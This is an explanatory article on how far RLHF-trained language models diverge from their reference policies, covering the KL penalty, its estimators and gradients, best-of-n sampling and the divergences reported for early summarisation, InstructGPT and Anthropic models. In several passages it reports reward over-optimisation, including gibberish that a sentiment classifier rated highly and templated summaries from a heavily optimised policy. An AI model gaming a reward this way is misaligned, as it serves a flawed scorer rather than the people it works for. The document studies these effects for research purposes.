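# How far RLHF models move from their reference policies: measured KL divergences

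## What is a reference policy, and what does the KL penalty do?

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over all possible tokens. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a response gives the model's probability of producing that response to a given prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes these probabilities by training the model to score well with a second model that predicts human preferences. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the probabilities drift from those of a fixed earlier model, called the reference policy. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model under training, seen as a distribution over responses to a prompt. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution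 differs from another.

### The training stages and their reference models

Pretraining on a very large body of text produces the base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" might go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because that extends the pattern. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses, and after it the model replies that the capital is Paris.

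RLHF normally comes next. People compare responses to the same prompt, developers fit a reward model to those comparisons, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that the reward model scores highly. The best-known early case is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts to produce an SFT model, fitted a reward model to rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, and then ran the PPO algorithm on 31,000 prompts. The KL penalty measured divergence from the SFT model, not from GPT-3.

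That choice is common but not universal. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran most of their summarisation training directly on a pretrained GPT-2, so their reference was the pretrained model sampled at a lower temperature. For their other tasks, continuing fiction in a given style, they first fine-tuned GPT-2 on books and used the result as the reference.

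*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO still needs a reference policy, usually the SFT model. Later pipelines often add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer. In *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe, RLVR follows DPO and uses the DPO model as the reference for the KL divergence.

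| Stage | Starting model | Usual reference |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Base model | None |
| RLHF with PPO | SFT model | SFT model |
| DPO | SFT model | SFT model |
| RLVR after DPO | DPO model | DPO model |

The cell for SFT is empty because the standard SFT loss rewards the model for assigning high probability to the example responses and contains no term for distance from the base model.

Some recent pipelines don't fit the table. The Olmo 3 developers also run RLVR on a DPO model, and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that this gave better results than starting from the SFT model. But according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), their instruction-following variant goes through two rounds of SFT before DPO, so "the SFT model" could mean either of two checkpoints. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a pipeline that begins with distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) and DPO, then mixes reinforcement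 learning with short SFT stages and checkpoint averaging. The reference can also change during training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that some iterative versions of GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, use the current policy as the reference. A divergence figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model it is measured from.

### KL divergence over whole responses

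Write π(y|x) for the policy's probability of giving response y to prompt x, and ρ(y|x) for the reference's probability of the same response. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y|x) ln [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)],

where the sum runs over every possible response. It is easiest to read as an average. Draw a response from the policy, work out how many times likelier the policy makes it than the reference does, take the logarithm, and average over many draws. A published figure normally averages over a set of prompts as well. Nobody can enumerate all responses, so developers estimate the sum from samples.

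KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. At a divergence of 1 nat, a typical response from the policy is about 2.7 times more likely under the policy than under the reference. At 10 nats, it is about 22,000 times more likely.

Consider a model that refuses a certain kind of request 50% of the time, and suppose that further training raises this to 90%. Refusals have become 1.8 times as likely and answers 0.2 times as likely, so the divergence of the new model from the old is

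0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37 nats.

If the model refused every time, the divergence would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A very visible change in behaviour can therefore produce a divergence of less than one nat. The calculation counts only the choice between refusing and answering. If the new model also words its refusals differently, the divergence over whole responses is larger, so 0.37 nats is a lower bound for the earlier example.

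The order of the two models matters. The divergence of the old model from the new one is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. KL divergence is therefore not a mathematical distance, though Lambert notes that practitioners call it one for convenience. RLHF almost always puts the policy first. In that order, the divergence is large when the policy often gives responses that the reference would hardly ever give. It grows much less when the policy merely stops giving some of the reference's responses.

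### The penalised objective and its ideal solution

RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π‖ρ).

The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence. In practice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the reward model scores the response once, at the end, while the penalty applies at each token and equals β times the difference between the trained policy's and the reference policy's log-probabilities for that token.

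This objective has an exact best answer, at least on paper:

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Here r is the reward and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal policy is the reference with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. Substituting ρ exp(r/β) = Z π* into the objective shows why, because it gives β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise. As *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasises, the penalty therefore gives the problem a single best policy, whereas reward alone may leave many tied.

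*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the same formula as a Bayesian update, in which the reference policy is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the ideal policy is the posterior.

To see what β does in the refusal example, suppose the reference refuses half the time and the reward model scores every refusal one point above every answer. The ideal policies are then as follows.

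| β | Share of refusals | KL from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | practically 100% | 0.69 |

A large β keeps the policy close to the reference, even when other responses would score higher, while a small β lets the policy concentrate its probability on the highest-scoring responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that as β approaches zero, only the best-scoring responses that the reference can produce remain. The divergence is far from proportional to the change in β. It rises sixfold as β falls from 1 to 0.1, but does not visibly change between 0.1 and 0.01, because the policy already puts nearly all its probability on those responses.

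A response that is rare under the reference policy needs a larger reward to become common. The comparison of two responses in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) implies that if the reference produces one response a thousand times less often than the other, the rarer one's reward must be higher by β ln 1000, or about 6.9β, for the two to become equally likely. The rarer response remains less likely until the reward gap reaches that size, after which the odds can shift quickly in its favour.

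DPO uses the same formula, solved for the reward: r = β ln(π*/ρ) + β ln Z. The constant Z cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the model's own probability ratios can replace the reward model's scores. The coefficient β remains in the loss and controls how far the preference data can move the policy from the reference. But DPO in its usual form does not sample from the policy during training, so it does not produce a running measurement of the divergence as PPO does.

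Notation varies enough to cause mistakes. Lambert sometimes writes the penalty coefficient as λ. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), β is an inverse temperature, so a larger value weakens the penalty.

### Why developers penalise divergence

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) gave two reasons for the penalty, which later work repeats. The penalty acts as an entropy bonus, rewarding varied responses and so discouraging the policy from settling on one. It also keeps the policy's responses similar to those used to train the reward model, where the model's scores are most trustworthy. Ouyang and colleagues stated the second reason more briefly, as mitigating over-optimisation of the reward model, in which the policy finds responses that score well but that people would not like.

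The argument from variety holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues show that, even then, a policy that maximises reward alone should put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on the few that tie for first place. They partly accept the objection that summarisation and translation need only a single best output, but reply that a full distribution also carries information about the model's uncertainty, and that the most likely output is often a poor one.

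An experiment by Ziegler and colleagues suggests that rewarding variety is not enough to keep a model's text coherent. They trained a small GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction, with a classifier of positive sentiment as the reward. Without a KL penalty, the model produced the same gibberish for each of the passages they print, beginning with an exclamation mark and "These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated such output 99.97% positive. When they replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards only variety, the gibberish became a little more varied and scored just as well. The bonus lacked the KL penalty's pull towards ordinary language. The researchers counted that pull as part of the definition of these tasks, because the human labellers judged style and the KL term had to supply coherence and relevance.

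An accident in the same project shows the limits of the penalty. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language in place. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else, in fluent prose. Keeping a model close to the reference policy protects its fluency but cannot correct a reward that favours the wrong output.

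The case for the penalty is somewhat different in RLVR, which has no fitted reward model whose scores might become unreliable far from its training data. Tülu 3 still used the penalty. In its experiments, models that diverged further from the starting point typically had lower average scores across a range of benchmarks, even when they did well on the training task. In this setting, the penalty serves mainly to preserve abilities that the reward does not test.

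### Coefficient, divergence reached and distance from the base model

β is a setting, not a measure of how far a model has moved, and its effect depends on the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward to have a variance of 1 on the reference policy's responses, while the Tülu 3 developers gave 10 points for a correct answer. If the reward is multiplied by ten, β must also be multiplied by ten to keep the same trade-off.

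The divergence a run reaches depends on the details of training as well as on β, even when the reward and the reference are the same. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with equal β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence. Training also stops before it reaches the ideal policy, so the learning rate and the number of steps affect the divergence. The starting model matters too. At the same β, the Tülu 3 developers saw a larger divergence when RLVR began from an SFT model than when it began from a DPO model, though both runs could reach the same reward.

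If developers reset the reference between rounds of training, each round's KL divergence from its own reference might be modest even though the model moves well away from where it began. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows mathematically that if each of k rounds uses the same reward and KL coefficient β, reaches the ideal solution, and supplies the reference for the next, the final result is the ideal solution of a single run with coefficient β/k. In theory, five rounds at β = 0.1 are therefore equivalent to one at 0.02. In the paper's experiments, the two methods earned similar scores from the reward model, but resetting gave significantly better results on the true reward, so the equivalence does not capture all the effects of training.

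The final model's KL divergence from the base model has to be calculated separately, because the divergences between successive training stages do not add up to it. Suppose a base model refuses 5% of the time, its SFT version 50% and its RLHF version 90%. Counting only whether the model refuses, the SFT model's divergence from the base is 0.83 nats, and the RLHF model's divergence from the SFT model is 0.37 nats. The RLHF model's divergence from the base is 2.38 nats, about twice the sum. If RLHF had instead brought refusals back down to 5%, the divergence from the base on this measure would be zero, although both stages had changed the model.

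Developers often publish β but seldom the divergence reached, so for most models it is unclear whether the penalty binds and which training stage moves the model most. The penalty binds if weakening or removing it would change the result of training. A small divergence does not prove this, since a low learning rate or a short run could also produce one. Even a strict penalty measured from the SFT model does not limit how far SFT had already moved the model from its base.

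## How is the divergence measured, and when can two figures be compared?

To estimate the divergence, developers have the policy respond to a set of prompts, then compute the probability that the policy and the reference each assign to every token, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on post-training shows the remaining steps in a few lines of code. For each response, developers sum the log-probabilities of the tokens under each model and subtract the reference's total from the policy's. The published figure is the average of these differences over responses and prompts.

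Suppose the policy gave the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, and the reference gave them 0.25, 0.9 and 0.5. The differences in log-probability are 0.69, 0 and −0.22, so the response contributes their sum, 0.47 nats. Working token by token is exact because, as Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, the divergence over whole responses equals the expected sum of the divergences between the two models' next-token distributions.

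### Three estimators

A single response gives only a noisy estimate, and the simple difference in log-probabilities is negative whenever the reference assigns the response a higher probability than the policy does. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020), a blog post that most later work cites, compares this difference with two alternatives. The table applies the three formulas to the earlier example, in which the policy refuses a request 90% of the time, the reference refuses it 50% of the time, and the true divergence is 0.37 nats. In the formulas, r is ρ(y|x)/π(y|x), the reference's probability of a sampled response divided by the policy's.

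| Estimator | Formula | Unbiased? | Can be negative? | Value for a refusal | Value for an answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −ln r | Yes | Yes | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| k2 | ½(ln r)² | No | No | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| k3 | r − 1 − ln r | Yes | No | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

An unbiased estimator is correct on average over many samples. k3 adds the term r − 1 to k1. This term averages to zero because the reference's probabilities sum to one, so k3 has the same average as k1, but its individual values are never negative.

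Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. At a true divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.4 times for k2 and k3. The bias of k2 was 0.2%. At 0.5 nats, the bias of k2 rose to 25%, while k1 was hardly noisier than the others. He concluded that k3 appeared strictly better than k2.

That advice suits distributions that are close together, but RLHF policies often move far from their references. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) trained a GPT-2 with DPO to write positive film reviews and measured its divergence from the original model. They drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. The true divergence was 6.76 nats. With one response per prompt, k1 averaged 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, whereas k3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation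 of 2.54. k3 did worse because the original model often wrote negative reviews and the trained one hardly ever does, so r is enormous when one appears in the sample. k3 is still unbiased in theory, and Amini and colleagues attribute its low average to numerical instability. They applied k3 to whole responses, but training code generally applies it to single tokens, where the ratios are less extreme.

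Amini and colleagues instead recommend a Rao-Blackwellised estimator. The policy still generates the response, but at each position the program computes the exact divergence between the two models' distributions over the entire vocabulary, rather than using only the sampled token. It then sums these values, so the only randomness comes from the preceding text. The estimate is unbiased, never negative and never noisier than k1, and in the film review test its standard deviation was 0.11. The method adds little computation, because the models compute the full distributions anyway.

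Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) have since used the method beyond toy problems. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, they used it to compute the penalty when training an 11-billion-parameter Norwegian model with reinforcement learning. They describe the usual sampled estimate as very rough and sometimes negative. But the choice between k1 and the exact method matters much less for a published average over thousands of responses than it does within a training step.

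### The same estimators as a penalty

Training code also uses these estimators to penalise divergence, and an estimator that measures the divergence correctly can still give the wrong gradient when used as a penalty. The policy's parameters affect the divergence by setting the log-ratio for each response and by determining how often the policy produces that response. If a program adds the estimate to the loss and differentiates it for responses already sampled, the gradient includes only the first effect.

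Tang and Munos worked out the gradient that each estimator gives when differentiated. The gradient of k1 averages zero. The reference's log-probability does not depend on the policy's parameters, so only the gradient of ln π is left, and its average is zero because probabilities always sum to one. Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of KL(ρ‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction. Differentiating k2 gives the right gradient, even though k2 is the only one of the three that is biased as an estimate of the divergence itself. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) builds a training loss on that property. Tang and Munos found such errors in places including the open-source libraries TRL and Open Instruct and the published pseudocode for GRPO. They add that the usual sum of per-token losses misses part of the gradient in any case, because it ignores how early tokens affect later ones.

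The older approach, used in PPO, subtracts the KL estimate from the reward. With this approach, k1 gives the correct gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares the two placements on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both trained on competition mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient of the penalty | Behaviour in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
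| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at some values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Biased, towards the opposite direction of KL | Stable |

Of the two stable settings, k1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, led to higher accuracy than k3 in the loss. With Qwen at β = 0.05, the relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. With Llama, it was about 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. Results from two models and one training task are weak evidence of how large the benefit would be elsewhere.

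*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reached similar conclusions with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, at β = 0.5. Training with k1 in the loss was nearly indistinguishable from training with no penalty. Both k2 and k3 in the loss restrained the policy, and k2 kept it closer to the reference. Their analysis shows why. With the correct gradient, the pull on a response is proportional to ln(π/ρ), while with k3 in the loss it is proportional to 1 − ρ/π, which can never exceed 1. If the policy has made a response a thousand times likelier than the reference did, the correct pull is 6.9 and the k3 pull is just under 1. If the response has become a thousand times rarer, the k3 pull is too strong, at 999 instead of 6.9.

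The same value of β therefore does not set the same penalty in a PPO run and a GRPO run, even if the rewards have the same scale. A run with k1 in the loss has effectively no penalty, whatever coefficient its developers publish. These problems arise in the gradient and do not affect the measured divergence.

### Response length

A per-response figure is the sum of the divergence over all the tokens, so it usually grows with length. Dividing it by the length gives the per-token figure. A divergence of 10 nats comes to 0.42 nats per token over 24 tokens, but only 0.01 over 1,000 tokens. On average, the policy's next-token choices differ markedly from the reference's in the first case and are almost the same in the second. A model that diverges by 0.01 nats per token over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning diverges by 100 nats per response.

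Converting a published figure between per-token and per-response divergence requires the average response length on the same prompts, measured after training because RLHF can change how much a model writes. If responses double in length and the per-token divergence stays the same, the per-response divergence doubles.

A per-token figure can be calculated in two ways, and readers can't tell from the figure alone which was used. Suppose one response has 10 tokens, another has 1,000, and each contributes 5 nats. Dividing the total divergence by the total number of tokens gives about 0.01 nats per token. Dividing each response's divergence by its own length and then averaging gives about 0.25. Multiplying by the average length recovers the per-response figure only with the first method.

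### Other reasons why figures differ

Differences in convention, as well as length, can make two figures hard to compare. The next table shows the divergence under different conventions for the RLHF model from the earlier example, which refuses a certain kind of request 90% of the time, compared with 50% for its SFT version and 5% for its base model. As before, the calculation includes only the choice between refusing and answering.

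| Convention | Result (nats) |
|---|---|
| KL of the policy from the SFT model | 0.37 |
| KL in the opposite direction | 0.51 |
| Sampled at temperature 0.5, scored at temperature 1, using k1 | 0.56 |
| The same, using k3 | 0.17 |
| Only one prompt in ten is a request of this kind | 0.04 |
| KL of the policy from the base model | 2.38 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence from the SFT model | 0.10 |

The highest KL figure is about 60 times the lowest, although the model is the same in every row.

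Papers name the two directions of the divergence inconsistently. Lambert calls KL(π‖ρ), the usual penalty, the reverse KL, as do Liu and colleagues, but Tang and Munos use "reverse" for KL(ρ‖π). Readers can identify the direction from a formula or from a statement of which model generated the responses, since the samples must come from the model that appears first in the divergence. Published work uses both directions. Lambert's lecture describes a study of forgetting by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that KL(π₀‖π), with the original model first, predicted how much of its earlier ability a model lost. They measured it on data from the new task. Their values can't be compared with the KL that a PPO run logs.

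Sampling temperature sharpens the next-token distribution when it is below 1 and flattens it when it is above 1. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 is unbiased only if the tokens were sampled from the same distribution that is used to score them. The same holds for k1. In the example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the share of refusals in the sample from 90% to 99%. Scoring that sample with the probabilities at temperature 1 makes k1 too high and k3 too low. Scoring both models at temperature 0.5 would fix the mismatch but give 0.63 nats, because the sharpened policy is a different distribution.

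The published figure is an average over prompts, so it depends on which prompts are used. In the table, the two models behave identically on nine prompts in ten, which makes the average a tenth of the average divergence on the remaining prompts. For the same reason, a figure measured on the training prompts can differ from one measured on general conversation, and neither gives the divergence on the prompts where the model changed most.

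The choice of reference accounts for the largest value in the table, since a divergence from the SFT model leaves out whatever SFT did.

Some papers report Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of KL. It is the mean of the two models' KL divergences from the average of their distributions. It is the same whichever model comes first, and it never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Two policies with KL divergences of 10 and 100 nats from their references could both have Jensen–Shannon divergences just under 0.69, so there is no formula for converting it into KL.

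### Best-of-n as a yardstick

A divergence of 6 nats means little by itself. Best-of-n sampling gives it a more concrete meaning: draw n responses from the reference policy and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. This procedure involves no training, yet it defines a new distribution over responses, and its divergence from the reference is approximately

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This result follows from ranking every possible response by its reward and giving it a position u between 0 and 1, so that a single draw from the reference is uniform over that range. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the ratio of its probability to the reference's. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over best-of-n draws gives ln n − (n − 1)/n, where the first term comes from the factor n and the second from the power of u.

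| n | KL by the formula (nats) | Highest possible win rate against one draw |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the reward model prefers the selected response to an ordinary one, and it can be at most n/(n + 1). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which credits the KL formula to Stiennon and colleagues, used best-of-n sampling with n as high as 60,000. Going much further is hardly practical, because reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion draws per prompt.

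Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the best-of-n formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which earns the higher reward. Best-of-n can at most choose the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, whereas the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. At n = 16, the formula gives 1.8 nats, but the true divergence is 0.69 nats.

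The formula fails when the n draws are likely to contain the same response more than once. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and δ of one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005 nats. Long, open-ended answers easily meet such a condition at moderate n, but short factual ones do not. When Beirami and colleagues tried the question "What is the capital of France?" on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the formula was already quite inaccurate at n of about 20. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the proof to reward models that give different responses the same score. It also showed that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many possible responses, each with its own reward, and the rewards vary continuously.

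For most chat prompts, the usual formula is therefore sound, and where it errs, it overstates how far best-of-n has moved. It applies only to KL(π‖ρ). For the opposite direction, KL(ρ‖π), Mroueh's bound is n − 1 − ln n, or 12.2 nats at n = 16, almost seven times the usual figure. This bound is larger because best-of-n makes the reference's low-reward responses extremely rare, and KL(ρ‖π) weights that change heavily.

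### Equal divergence, unequal change

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in reward, so a policy at 6 nats may have improved less than best-of-1,000 would at about the same KL. They advise against using KL to compare how strongly two different methods have optimised a model. Their reason is that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds to the divergence without making the responses better or worse, while a very small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially.

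Suppose a model chooses between two near-synonyms at every position, and training shifts the odds from 50:50 to 57:43. Each choice adds about 0.01 nats, so the total over 1,000 tokens is about 10 nats, yet a reader might not notice any change. The earlier switch from refusing half the time to refusing every time added only 0.69 nats. Per-token averages make the change in refusals look even smaller, because the decision to refuse may take only a few tokens.

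Pinsker's inequality, which Mroueh uses to relate divergence to reward, implies that the frequency of any behaviour can change by at most √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats per response, no behaviour can have changed in frequency by more than 10 percentage points, averaged over the prompts measured. This supports the common view, which Beirami and colleagues share, that a small divergence preserves the reference model's abilities. But the limit rises to 50 points at 0.5 nats and 100 points at 2 nats, so above 2 nats the inequality no longer constrains the change.

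## What divergences did the first RLHF papers report?

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic published four papers that later RLHF pipelines build on. OpenAI reported divergences of 6 to 18 nats per response for its main models, well above the 2 nats at which Pinsker's inequality stops limiting how much behaviour can change. Anthropic gave only a rough ceiling of 100 nats. The responses behind these figures were at most 128 tokens long, so the change per token was considerable. OpenAI gave no divergence alongside the main results for InstructGPT, the best known of these models.

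### Targets of 6 and 10 nats

Ziegler and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue passages of fiction. The model read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and wrote 24 more. In one task human labellers chose the most positive continuation, and in the other the most vividly descriptive. Since equal β did not guarantee equal divergence, the researchers set a target and let a controller adjust β:

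e = (KL(π‖ρ) − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e)

If the target is 10 nats and the divergence is 10.5, e is 0.05 and β rises by 0.5%. At 12 nats or more, e reaches its limit and β rises by 2% per update, which doubles it in 35 updates. Early in training the policy is close to the reference, so β shrinks by 2% per update until the divergence reaches 8 nats, and then more slowly. The limits on e stop a single noisy estimate from changing β by much. Each run had about 1,950 batches, so if β changes once per batch, there are plenty of updates for it to reach a suitable value.

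Ziegler and colleagues set a target KL divergence of 6 nats for the descriptive task and 10 nats for the positive one, or 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. They don't report the measured divergences of the finished policies or the final values of β, although a working controller should have kept the divergence near its target.

At 10 nats the text was still fluent and on topic. In one excerpt, three people approach a constable at a police station. Somebody smiles at them in all three continuations printed from the trained model, while nobody smiles in any of the original model's. Labellers preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for positive continuations and 86% for descriptive ones.

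The reference was a GPT-2 fine-tuned on books, with its temperature lowered to 0.7, so the measured divergence doesn't include the change caused by lowering the temperature. Training also gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, because labellers found complete sentences easier to judge. If half of the reference's continuations had such a full stop, learning to include one every time would alone account for ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of the target divergence.

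In a preliminary experiment, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the labellers with a sentiment classifier and trained a smaller GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, using a target divergence of 8 nats in some runs. Because they knew the true reward, they could also estimate the ideal policy by drawing many continuations from the reference and weighting each by exp(r/β). After 2 million continuations, the length of the main runs, the trained policies received clearly less reward than the ideal policy at the same divergence. Longer training closed most of the gap. The main models had therefore probably gained less reward than was possible at 6 or 10 nats.

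The model that wrote gibberish without a penalty was trained on reward from the same classifier. Ziegler and colleagues give no divergence for that model. The figure of 30 nats that accompanies the samples is the entropy target for the variant with an entropy bonus. If a policy writes the same text whatever the prompt, its divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reference gives to that text. As a rough estimate, if the reference gave each of the 24 tokens one chance in a thousand, the divergence would be 166 nats, or 6.9 per token.

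For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues published the KL coefficient β but no divergence. They fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, with summaries of up to 75 tokens. The models changed a great deal under these penalties. After training, they copied whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% of the time for Reddit. These rates were only 30% and 6% when reinforcement learning started from a model already fine-tuned on human-written summaries, so the starting model strongly influenced the result. A change of this size could not be predicted from the coefficients.

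### Summaries at 14, 18 and 250 nats

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on Reddit posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, written by the original posters, and used the fine-tuned models as reference policies for reinforcement learning. They trained a series of reward models during the project and reported both β and the divergence for six policies.

| Model size | Reward model | β | KL reached (nats) | β × KL |
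|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | First | 0.35 | 1.8 | 0.63 |
| 1.3 billion | Third | 0.10 | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| 1.3 billion | Third | 0.07 | 9.4 | 0.66 |
| 1.3 billion | Third | 0.05 | 19.0 | 0.95 |
| 1.3 billion | Fourth | 0.05 | 18.0 | 0.90 |
| 6.7 billion | Fourth | 0.05 | 14.0 | 0.70 |

The last two rows are the final models. The three policies trained against the third reward model also shared a reference policy, so they show the effect of β most clearly. Lowering β from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the divergence fivefold.

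The last column gives the average penalty in units of reward. The reward model scores summaries on a log-odds scale, so a summary that scores 0.9 higher than another should win 71% of comparisons. The penalty therefore subtracted a substantial amount from the smaller final model's reward.

At the same β, the larger final model moved less from its reference policy than the smaller one did. Labellers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, and they preferred the larger model's significantly more often. Size may not fully explain the smaller divergence, because the larger model also had its own reward model and a learning rate about half as high.

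Stiennon and colleagues limited summaries to 48 tokens and noted that the trained models tended to write close to the limit. At 48 tokens per summary, the final divergences come to 0.38 nats per token for the smaller model and 0.29 for the larger. An average length of 24 tokens would double these figures.

The best-of-n formula equates 18 nats with picking the best of about 180 million summaries, and 14 nats with picking the best of about 3 million. The gain in quality was much smaller than selection on that scale would suggest. At the same average reward, labellers judged the PPO and best-of-n summaries to be about equally good, although the PPO policies had moved further from the reference. The comparison may slightly favour best-of-n, because the researchers drew its candidates from the reference at a temperature of 0.7 and the formula counts only the distance from that sharpened version.

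The final human evaluations used temperature 0, at which the model always picks the most likely next token. The listed divergences therefore do not describe the sharper policies that labellers judged.

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise a policy against their third reward model before its summaries got worse. They trained policies with a range of KL penalty coefficients and had labellers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation increased, labellers preferred the policies' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher reward model scores corresponded to worse summaries.

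"Learning to summarize from human feedback" prints samples from a policy at 250 nats, for which it lists no coefficient. Over 48 tokens, that is about 5.2 nats per token, so a typical token was about 180 times likelier under the policy than under the reference. The summaries follow much the same template whatever the post is about. Somebody "stubbornly postponees" something, followed by three question marks, a complaint about negative effects, and a profane demand for change that often ends in "pls halp". A post about a broken fridge and one about a colleague watching Netflix at work get nearly the same wording. The researchers point out that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post.

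### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and to a much wider range of tasks, including customers' requests for stories, ideas, answers and rewritten text.

PPO with the usual KL penalty still lowered the models' scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The researchers therefore added a second term to the objective, and they use the name InstructGPT for the models trained with it:

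expected reward − β × KL(π‖SFT) + γ × expected ln π(pretraining text).

The new term rewards the model for continuing to assign high probability to text from its pretraining data. Raising this term is equivalent to lowering KL(pretraining data ‖ policy). Like the KL penalty, it restrains the policy, but it applies to ordinary text instead of responses to prompts, and it pulls the policy towards the pretraining data instead of the SFT model. Knowing β would therefore not be enough to describe the whole restraint on InstructGPT.

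Ouyang and colleagues give no achieved divergence in their account of the training or in their main results. Their preference figures set only a lower limit. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Two responses from the same model would each win half the time, so the policy's divergence from GPT-3 must be at least

0.85 ln(0.85/0.5) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.5) ≈ 0.27 nats.

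The true divergence could be many times higher than this minimum. For Ziegler and colleagues' positive continuations, which won 88% of the time, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0.33 nats, while the controller's target was 10. The minimum for InstructGPT is also for the distance from the base model, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from SFT and how much from reinforcement learning.

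### Anthropic's dialogue models

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained seven models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters to respond well in conversation. They set the KL coefficient, λ, to 0.001 and reported that the divergence was typically below 100 nats.

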